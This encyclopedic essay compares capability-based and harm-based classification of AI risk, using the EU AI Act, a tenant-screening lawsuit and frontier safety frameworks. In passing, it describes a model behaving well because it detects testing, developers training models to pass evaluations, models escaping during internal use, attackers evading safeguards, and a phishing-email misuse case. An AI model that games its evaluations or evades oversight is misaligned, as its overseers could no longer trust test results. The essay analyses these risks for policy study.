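# Accountability critiques of capability-centered AI risk framing

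## Capability, harm and accountability

People who study or regulate artificial intelligence classify its risks in two main ways. Capability-based classification groups risks by what a model can do, such as find software flaws or help someone make a weapon. Harm-based classification groups them by the injury or loss people suffer and who suffers it. Critics of the capability-based approach say it draws attention to the model and away from the companies, public bodies and officials who choose how to use it. Others reply that the harm-based approach leaves the companies that train models unaccountable until harm has occurred.

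The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. According to *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can serve many uses its developer did not specify. An AI system is the working product, which may or may not contain such a model.

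The EU AI Act's rules for uses of AI and its rules for models overlap because both consider harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. "Systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models, refers both to those models' capabilities and to their effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. The two sets of rules differ in whether a regulator looks first at the use or at the model.

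Three groups recur in the argument. A developer is an organisation that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system on or for other people, and it can also be a developer. Affected people bear the effects of a system whether or not they use it. The EU AI Act divides the first two groups slightly differently, because its "provider" can be a company that trains a model or one that builds a product on somebody else's model. The Act as adopted in 2024 also defines importers, distributors and authorised representatives. It does not define affected persons, although the phrase appears in one of its other definitions.

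### One model, two problems

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A screening company uses the model to score rental applications, and landlords reject applicants with low scores. Some rejections are mistakes because the screening counted, for example, a dismissed eviction case or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The developer's tests also show that the model can break into well-protected computers. This puts it past the developer's capability threshold for cyberattacks, the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Nobody has yet used the model in a cyberattack.

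The screening company and the landlord both count as deployers here, since one puts the system to use for landlords and the other puts it to use on applicants. (Under EU law the screening company would be a provider and only the landlord a deployer.)

Both halves of the example have close real-world counterparts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026), a fact sheet from a US civil rights coalition, describes systems that already run criminal background checks, assess eviction history and pull credit scores for landlords. One such product led to a class action. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) describes how Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher. The landlord's management company rejected her based on a score from the firm SafeRent. Louis sent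 references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, but the management company replied that it took no appeals and could not override the result. SafeRent argued in court that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. Each company thus attributed the decision to the other. SafeRent's algorithm was designed to score renters, whereas the product in the imaginary case is built on a general-purpose model, which involves a third company.

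OpenAI first applied its safeguards for "High" cyber capability to a general-purpose model in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that early tests of a coming model, Astra, could not rule out the "Critical" level. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused any internal use of Astra that did not yet meet them. Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, including testing, before or without public release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

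Applied to the imaginary model, the two classifications produce very different records:

| | Capability-based classification | Harm-based classification |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | The model's results on cyberattack tests | Wrongful rejections and what they cost the applicants |
| Whom it names | The developer | The applicants, and the screening company or landlord if someone traces the cause |
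| What triggers a duty | Passing the threshold, even if no attack has happened | An injury, or a use that lawmakers expect to injure people |

A record of harm does not necessarily identify who is responsible for it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, which includes an entry on the SafeRent case, *AI Discrimination Lawsuit Settled for $2.2 Million* (2024). The entry's labels cover economic, reputational and psychological harm as well as harm to human rights, but the only label for "affected stakeholders" is "Other". The summary names SafeRent, but no label marks it as the responsible party, and the entry does not mention the management company that refused the appeal. The entry's AI-generated explanation also treats the discrimination as established, although the settlement did not establish it.

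### Who answers, to whom, for what

The idea of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship in which an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, but if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. By this standard, a developer that publishes its test results is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when someone can question it about the results and impose consequences for a bad answer.

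The definition makes it possible to check the vague complaint that "nobody is accountable." In the tenant case, the accountable party might be the landlord, the screening company or the developer. It might answer to a court, a housing regulator or the applicants for refusing an appeal or selling a score it never tested. The consequence might be damages or an order to withdraw the product. If any of these elements is missing, the accountability relationship fails.

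Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writes as though a model could itself be accountable, and objects that people today can neither question AI nor sanction it. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, uses Bovens's definition of accountability to argue that the people and organisations that design and use an algorithm have to answer for it, because the algorithm cannot hold obligations, explain its behaviour or face consequences. Johnson's view is more useful here. A strategy adviser interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) pointed out the practical difficulty that punishment makes little sense for a machine nobody can rehabilitate.

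Johnson also suggests that the largest forum is everyone whom algorithmic decisions affect or might affect. In practice, the press, expert bodies and campaign groups usually act for them. Louis's attempt to appeal shows why, since she had a complaint and evidence but could not make either company respond until she sued.

Even a forum with power may struggle to find the right actor, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When a decision passes through several people or offices, outsiders cannot easily tell who contributed what. He had public bodies in mind, but a chain of developer, screening company and landlord presents the same difficulty. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* cites a behavioural study in which landlords who read simulated screening reports relied mainly on the score, even though the underlying data often showed that a court had dismissed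 a charge or an eviction suit. Landlords may act differently in real lettings, but the finding weakens the defence that a vendor merely advises and the landlord decides. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that if nobody sorts out the contributions, people will see the harm as an accident and the victims will bear the consequences of the "bad luck".

### Blame, payment and timing

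*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that deciding whom to blame and deciding who should pay require different information, and that answering one question does not settle the other. To blame the screening company, one would want to know what it tested, what it knew about false matches and whether it could have fixed them. A legislature could make the company compensate a rejected applicant by adopting a rule that whoever sells the score pays for its errors, even if the seller was careful.

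The SafeRent settlement required payment without any finding of blame. Bedayn reported that the company agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and to stop including its score in certain reports, such as those on applicants who use housing vouchers, but admitted no fault. People also seem to treat blame and payment as separate questions. In an experiment that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

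A before-the-fact duty is a legal or voluntary obligation that applies before anyone has suffered harm, such as testing a model for cyberattack skill or checking a tenant score for errors. After-the-fact liability is an obligation to pay or accept punishment once harm has occurred.

Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, but that doesn't limit it to liability after an injury, because only the conduct has to come first. If a developer skips a test that the law requires, a regulator can demand an explanation and impose a fine even if nobody misuses the model. Johnson makes the related point that public decisions to ban or restrict algorithms in a field supply the norms by which a forum can later judge the people who design and use those algorithms.

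Either classification, by capability or by harm, can be applied before or after an injury. A legislature can impose duties on landlords before the next applicant applies, based on the harms that tenant screening tends to cause. The EU's rules for high-risk uses work roughly this way. A record of dangerous capability could also matter after an attack, when victims ask what the developer knew. The objection that harm-based classification leads to action too late is therefore strongest against versions that require an injury first.

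### How the two approaches entered law and company policy

EU legislators initially focused on how AI is used. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (April 2021) sorted the risks of specific uses into four levels, from unacceptable to minimal. It had no separate chapter on general-purpose models.

According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council, which represents the member governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI during the negotiations in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own layered approach in June 2023. The Council's presidency explained in a November 2023 note that both institutions wanted to share responsibilities more fairly among the companies along the chain from model to product (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament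 and of the Council*, 2023). The EU's rules for models were therefore partly a response to an accountability problem, which counts somewhat against the idea that attention to models mainly lets companies avoid responsibility. The draft rules used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for capability, but they also counted a model's business users, which measures its reach.

Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 9 December 2023. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and its last rules for high-risk systems will apply from August 2028.

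Companies began publishing capability thresholds while those talks were under way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was an early frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left bias and misinformation to other work that it described as complementary. The policy also covered dangers from merely possessing a model, which might be stolen or escape during internal use. Wrongful rejections by a landlord would fall outside such a document, however many there were. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023.

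### Claims about attention and claims about duty

The criticism that capability-based classification hides who is responsible combines a factual claim and a normative one. The factual claim is that the framing leads legislators, journalists and researchers to focus on model abilities and give less attention to landlords and screening companies. Experiments and counts of news stories or bills can test this. The normative claim is that rules based on capabilities put duties on the wrong party, for instance on the developer when the landlord made the decision. Evidence about attention cannot settle this second claim, which depends on who could have prevented the harm, what prevention would have cost them, and who ought to bear the loss.

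The opposing charge, that harm-based classification reaches developers too late, also raises both a factual question, whether people who think in terms of harm overlook developers until after an injury, and a normative one, whether developers should have duties before then. The normative question depends on fairness and on how much risk the public should bear in the meantime. Waiting looks much worse when an attack could cripple a hospital than when a court can correct the error, but even a correctable error can leave an applicant without a home until the case is decided.

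Capability-centered framing could divert attention from present harms without assigning responsibility to the wrong party, and the reverse is also possible. If talk of cyberattacks has drawn legislators away from tenant screening, the developer may still owe the public careful testing, and the sensible remedy might be to add duties for landlords to the developer's. If legislators' attention hasn't moved, a law could still hold the wrong company responsible.

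An AI researcher interviewed for *No One to Blame* called the "science fiction idea of the autonomous conscious system" harmful because it "detracts from the real-life harm". One interviewee's impression is weak evidence that the idea draws attention away from real harm. Capability-based classification also doesn't depend on that idea, since a threshold for cyberattack skill does not assume that a model is conscious. The remark therefore counts against such classification only if the two ideas affect people's attention in the same way.

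## The argument that capability-based classification hides who is responsible

Critics give four independent reasons for saying that capability-based classification hides who is responsible. The first is that people can tell little about harm from a model's abilities unless they know who is using it and for what. The second is that technology companies have taken over a decision about acceptable risk that belongs to the public. The third is that a narrow group of experts overlooks harms that other researchers have documented. The fourth is that talking about what AI can do makes the technology itself sound responsible for harm.

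### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email. An attacker asks a model for a message telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are in an attachment. The message reads like ordinary office email. It is an attack only because the attachment contains malware, which the attacker never shows to the model. To be sure of stopping such messages, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails at all, which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people, as models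 did in their own small tests.

The argument assumes that whether an output does harm depends on facts outside the request, and that an attacker can keep those facts from the model. If both assumptions are true, training a model to refuse will let some attacks through and block innocent requests, so the main defences have to be outside the model. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering, and to disinformation, where a propagandist can take accurate news summaries from a model and add the misleading context later.

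The exceptions are outputs that do harm whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. The essay originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example in a footnote, but added that refusing to generate any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. This is a significant concession, because it implies that a refusal at the level of the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, provided that people can easily give up the innocent uses it blocks.

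The essay is also mainly about misuse, so it bears more on the cyberattack in the earlier rental example than on the rejected tenants. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and they accept that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. A wrong tenant score resembles flawed advice more than misuse, so even on their view someone should test the score.

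Narayanan and Kapoor suggest at the end of their essay that people still believe safety is a model property because it would be so convenient if it were true. A company could guarantee certain behaviour and be liable only when the guarantee failed. Suppose a developer guarantees that its model will not write malware. The developer is liable if a criminal tricks the model into writing some. But if the criminal asks for a polite email about a deadline and attaches malware bought elsewhere, the guarantee has held and the developer is not liable, although its model helped with both attacks. A focus on the model could therefore shield a company from liability without anyone intending it.

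Dropping that view leaves open who should be liable instead. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility then becomes "extremely messy" and that nobody has a good understanding of how to allocate liability for misuse. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because reviewing an account with hundreds of queries is easier than judging each query as it arrives. They also mention the "least cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For phishing, that might be the email provider, the model's host or the victim's employer, so applying the principle requires first working out what prevention would cost each of them.

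In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. O'Keefe thinks that telling which is which takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and aligning models has some use. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different readings of "model property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge safety by examining the model alone, while O'Keefe asks where a safety measure would work. A car's safety depends on the road and the driver, but it still makes sense to fit good brakes. If O'Keefe is right, a developer can have duties of its own even when others could also have prevented the harm.

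Companies may also be able to obtain the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless or dangerous and that attackers can invent a context within the request. It proposes verifying the user, for instance through an institutional affiliation or the "know-your-customer" checks that banks use. A university virologist might then get answers that an anonymous account could not. Verifying who users are does not establish what they intend, and an employee with excellent credentials can still write a phishing email. But the company would have to run the checks, so moving the defence outside the model need not move the duty away from the company.

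Narayanan and Kapoor also want more capability testing, but with a different aim. They would have testers build the strongest attack tools they can, to warn defenders when AI becomes able to choose a target from social media, write the email, take over the account and hide the traces. They argue that outsiders should lead this work because a developer has a reason not to look. If it found that its model could hack and that it had no way to prevent this, it would have to admit to knowingly releasing such a model. OpenAI did publish a finding about Astra's hacking ability in 2026, so this reason does not always stop developers from looking, but outsiders cannot easily see which tests a company chose not to run. Used this way, a capability test provides evidence about a company's conduct by showing what the company knew.

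The essay's risk estimates are dated. It cited work that both men contributed to on the "marginal" risk of releasing open models, meaning the risk beyond what existing models and tools already pose. That work estimated that the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The estimate for software flaws dates from more than two years before OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level, so it isn't a sound basis for judging current models. The argument about context doesn't depend on that estimate, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for the software's owner.

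### Who decides how safe is safe enough

A model can pass every test its developer sets and still be too dangerous if the developer chose a lenient standard. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, ask who had the right to choose that standard.

The argument uses Chauncey Starr's distinction between risk tolerance and risk thresholds. Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will withstand. A risk threshold, which is supposed to follow from that tolerance, is the level of exposure above which someone has to act and below which people may accept the risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit equal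 to the risks people normally accept in everyday life, which he put at about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

Engineers can estimate whether a reactor stays below that limit, but their training gives them no special authority on whether the limit is right. Starr thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with estimating the risk. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and AI safety organisations now also decide how much risk is acceptable, because governments have not agreed on a tolerance for AI. In Bovens's terms, a developer that writes the standard, runs the test and judges the result acts as its own forum.

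A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold. "This model can break into well-defended systems" describes an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how many people would suffer if they did. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with Safety Integrity Levels, an engineering standard under which a protective system at the top level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the bottom level up to once in ten. An inspector can check a system against those figures much more easily than against companies' promises that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe."

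Critics overstate their case when they say the frameworks leave "catastrophe" undefined, since Anthropic's 2023 policy did specify its size. Their main objection still holds, though, because risk also depends on likelihood. Someone has to decide, for people who will never read the policy, what likelihood of such an event is acceptable.

Starr's work also helps explain why such a policy leaves out the rejected tenant. He described two scales for valuing harm. The societal scale concerns the chance of an event that kills many people, and a policy that covers only harms that start at thousands of deaths uses this scale alone. The individual scale concerns what may happen to one person, and on it one person disabled for a year counts as worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Starr observed that democracies mix the two scales, while autocracies and armies lean towards the societal one.

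Critics who make this argument can still support action before people are hurt. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, want stricter checks on military AI before anyone uses it. Safety engineers prepare a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular setting, and regulators often use it to approve or reject the system. Khlaaf and Myers West want armed forces to keep to this established practice, and they criticise companies for resisting scrutiny in advance. They cite an Israeli military algorithm that used phone data from nearby cell towers to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A safety case for this specific use should expose that mistake, which a general test of ability probably would not. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Policy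 Brief* (2023) similarly called for regulation of civilian AI to begin at the development stage.

Khlaaf and Myers West accept that a society may need years or decades to agree on its tolerance for a technology, and their argument is weakest on what to do in the meantime. A developer that set no threshold during those years would be no more democratic than one that set its own, and probably less careful. Relying on existing standards works for a targeting system or a tenant-scoring tool, because these have a defined job. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single job and which a stranger might use to attack a hospital. On misuse, Khlaaf and Myers West say mainly that it is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and that claims about dangerous AI capabilities are speculative. The second claim was easier to defend in 2025 than after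 the Astra tests.

Khlaaf and Myers West's argument also concerns who sets the threshold, so it is weaker against a threshold adopted by a legislature. Elected politicians wrote the category of systemic risk into the EU AI Act, and a company subject to it is no longer the only judge of its own work. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly answer that the Act defines risk without setting an acceptable level. That leaves regulators and companies to settle it, which is better than leaving it to companies alone but still some way from the public deliberation that Starr had in mind.

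### Whose knowledge counts, and which harms

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about expertise in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases. The title also recalls *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. The researchers use studies of disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger to argue that a system can fail even when every part works as designed. They argue that one of the AI industry's mistakes is treating risk as a property of the model when it depends on the context of use.

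In one of their examples, developers built a US health-care model to find high-risk patients who needed extra care, and used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American health care, care for Black patients cost far less than care for others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias. A better score on the same test would not have helped, because a model could predict costs perfectly and still make this mistake. Someone who knew how poorer patients use clinics might have spotted it.

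The critique therefore extends to who is treated as an expert. Kroll and colleagues quote Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found that the community concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, had settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and did not engage with work from outside it. Kroll and colleagues would give more weight to the people who operate and maintain systems, and to professional sceptics, whom they call "curmudgeons". In one study they cite, a sociologist was particularly valuable in that role.

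The Challenger disaster, one of Kroll and colleagues' own examples, complicates their argument. The people with the right knowledge were involved. A few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather made a failure more likely, but pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a critic without independence, information or influence may provide the appearance of scrutiny and change nothing. A developer could therefore hire sociologists and invite tenants' groups to comment without becoming more accountable, unless it had agreed in advance to let some objections stop a release.

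The paper argues more convincingly about who gets blamed. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed and people who only supervise a machine tend to lose concentration. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Kroll and colleagues expect the same to happen to nurses whose job becomes catching a chatbot's bad advice on medicines. SafeRent similarly argued in its defence that landlords made the final decision, although a landlord who is free to ignore a score has far more control than the driver did.

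However, neither Uber nor SafeRent relied on a capability threshold. Kroll and colleagues themselves point out that factory owners and machine designers were already blaming injured workers for misusing machinery more than a century ago. Companies shift blame onto the nearest person under many kinds of arrangements, and abolishing capability-based classification would not stop them. The framing might give them a new excuse, though, if a company can say that its model passed the tests and so the user must be at fault.

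In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues tried to show which harms are overlooked. ("Foundation model" is roughly another name for a general-purpose model.) They reviewed 167 papers, mostly academic, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. Bias and social prejudice came up in 71 papers, misinformation in 45 and ecological damage in 19. Only two considered harm to individuals or society from extreme or catastrophic events. The researchers argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, by contrast, gave priority to catastrophe, and they call the difference a "visibility gap".

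The count is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how often researchers wrote about a harm, which can differ a lot from how many people suffered it or how badly. The researchers began with a core set of papers on algorithmic harms and followed their citations, and their database search left out reports and other writing from outside academic publishing, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The papers they reviewed date from 2023 or earlier. They also didn't count what governments discussed, so they measured only one side of the gap. The documented harms are still real, and the review is a good guide to what a summit agenda limited to catastrophe would omit.

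Thirty-seven of the papers raised cybersecurity harms to individuals, which puts the subject fourth on the list. Cyberattack is also one of the main abilities that developers set thresholds for. At least on this subject, researchers who start from harm and companies that start from capability have overlapping concerns.

Defenders of frontier safety frameworks can reply that a document about catastrophe may leave other harms to other work, as Anthropic's did. This defence is reasonable for one company's policy but less convincing for an international summit, at least if attention to one kind of risk does crowd out attention to the other. Governments at a summit have limited time, and the harms they leave off the agenda may not be discussed anywhere else.

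In their mapping, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues classify harms by whether they fall on individuals, society or the natural world. Much like the OECD's entry on SafeRent, these categories show who is harmed but not who caused the harm. A reader who learned from the review that chatbots can leak private data would still have to find out whether the company that trained the model, the company that built the product or someone else should be held responsible for a particular leak.

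### Builders and artefacts

The complaint that the technology gets the blame became prominent in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), which the research institute DAIR published.

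The four traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wrote that accountability lies with the builders of the artefacts, not the artefacts themselves. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) quotes their list of present dangers, which included exploited workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to a predetermined future, and called the race to build larger systems "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

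The critics argue that the letter's signatories presented AI as the one acting when they wrote of disruptions "that AI will cause". Such wording, they say, leads readers to think of the technology as an agent and lose sight of the company that chose to build and sell it. Anyone can confirm the wording, but the effect on readers is a psychological claim, and the critics offered no experiment in their statement to support it.

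The letter itself is an awkward example for the critics because its signatories talked about machines as though they were agents and gave companies instructions in the same passage. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced the text, in which the signatories asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace it. They then said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and called on all AI labs to pause.

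Capability thresholds show even more clearly who is responsible, since they make no sense without a developer to carry out what they require. After the Astra tests, for example, OpenAI paused some of its own work. The criticism applies much better to loose talk about what "AI" will do to society than to a frontier safety framework.

More subtly, a threshold can hide the decision to create an ability. People say that a model "reached" a level of ability, as though the company had come across it, when the company chose the training data, paid for the computing power and continued training. A rule that applies only once the ability exists does not address the choice to create it. This seems to be what the four authors meant by a set of decisions, and it is the best part of their argument. A developer could answer this criticism by explaining why it trained the model as well as what it did about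 the results. Legislators could also require safeguards before training starts.

A threshold can also be vague. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reports that Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". If nobody can tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, it is hard to hold the company accountable. But a better definition can fix this, and harm-based rules can be vague too.

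In the rental example, the cyberattack threshold names only the developer. That makes it hard to argue that the threshold hides developers, but there is a good case that it hides deployers, whose acts the Stochastic Parrots summary put first. Naming the developer also does not make it accountable if nobody outside can question or penalise it.

In a later paper, *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) say that their critique concerns the systems, the companies behind them and the governments under those companies' influence, and has nothing to do with users' personal ethics. This protects an office worker or a student from blame for a company's choices, but it fits the landlord less well, because the landlord is a user with power over someone else. Bender and Muldowney also consider it untenable to recognise the technology's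 harms while leaving room for "responsible" use. But if no use of a system can be responsible, there is less reason to distinguish a screening company that checks for false matches from one that doesn't, and regulators who start from harm need that distinction.

### Taking both capabilities and institutions seriously

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved in another direction since their 2024 essay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, would probably agree on that point. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said they would write less about AI's present-day effects and more about the medium term.

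With a third researcher, they have now combined the argument from context with high expectations of what AI will be able to do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and set out its position on a chart with two axes. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between an ability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the slowness of organisations.

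People who think only about potential expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who share the assumption and so focus on slowing the technology. People who think only about bottlenecks tend to treat existing institutions as fixed and to protect them from disruption. In medicine, for example, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply and ask how to make trials faster. They place themselves and a few others in the quadrant for people who take both seriously.

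They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They conclude that alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is only one defence among many, and that the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and mistakes. They also plan to keep measuring capabilities, including whether AI can carry out open-ended AI research, for early warning of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the same two things in 2024, defences outside the model and tests that give defenders early warning. Critics who use the argument from context to dismiss capability testing go further than the people who made it.

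Resilience does make responsibility harder to assign. If hospitals have to secure their computers and email providers have to improve their filters, many more organisations share the work of defence, and the developer can blame any of them after a successful attack. This worsens Bovens's problem of many hands. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that developers ought to bear some of it because they profit from the beneficial uses. They added that the law had no way to make developers do so.

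## The argument that harm-based classification reaches developers too late

If duties begin only when someone is injured, a developer can train a model that breaks into well-defended computers, test it, use it internally and sell access to it without having to explain itself to anyone. A rejected tenant can complain about the rejection, but if an attacker could use the model to shut down a hospital, its patients would have nothing to complain about until the attack. Compensation afterwards might be of little use to them.

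This objection to harm-based classification assumes that some harms are too large or too hard to reverse for a court to put right, and that the developer can often act before anyone else knows there is a problem. A person can accept both premises and still think that wrongful rejections matter just as much.

### The 2023 case for testing capabilities

A developer can act early only if it finds out early what its model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test for this. Dangerous-capability evaluations look for abilities such as exploiting software flaws or helping to build a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully. The researchers used "extreme" to mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

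"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it misbehaves. This rule leaves out how likely misuse is, which is Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to capability thresholds. The omission is practical, because a developer can measure an ability before release but not the intentions of people who have not yet used the model. A bad evaluation result is therefore a reason to take precautions and investigate further, but it does not predict how many people will be hurt.

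Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to test smaller models before a large training run and to repeat the tests during it, so that they could delay or stop the run. They suggested that in a mature system a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. These proposals partly answer the criticism in "Stochastic Parrots", because they cover the decision to create an ability as well as what the company does with it later.

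Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) why rules for particular uses would leave gaps. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them, and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, users found that a language model performed much better when asked to reason step by step. Safeguards in a released model can also fail, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. Models can also spread beyond the people allowed to use them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and let approved researchers download it. Within a week, people had posted copies on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A regulator who learns of a dangerous ability after copies have spread has no practical way to recall them.

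Anderljung and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that harm may depend on context that nobody can see while building the model. But they conclude that regulators should act during development, at release and afterwards, because rules for hospitals or power stations do not bind the criminals and hostile governments that might get hold of a model. This approach is compatible with also building defences outside the model.

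The proposals in both papers went well beyond self-regulation, although some contributors worked for leading developers and a reader might suspect that the companies were designing their own supervision. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary measures were unlikely to be enough, and considered compulsory reporting, penalties and licences. They also called for urgent action on the risks of existing AI systems and presented their rules as an addition to that work.

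In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model might behave well because it detected that it was being tested, that companies might train models to pass, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and that people might trust a good result too much. They also left out harm from models that do an important job badly, the kind of harm the wrongly rejected tenant suffered. Capability testing was never meant to find that mistake, so a legislature that adopted only this programme would not help her.

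### Waiting for evidence

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Opponents of regulation emphasized such admissions. In 2024 several California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an evidence-based approach.

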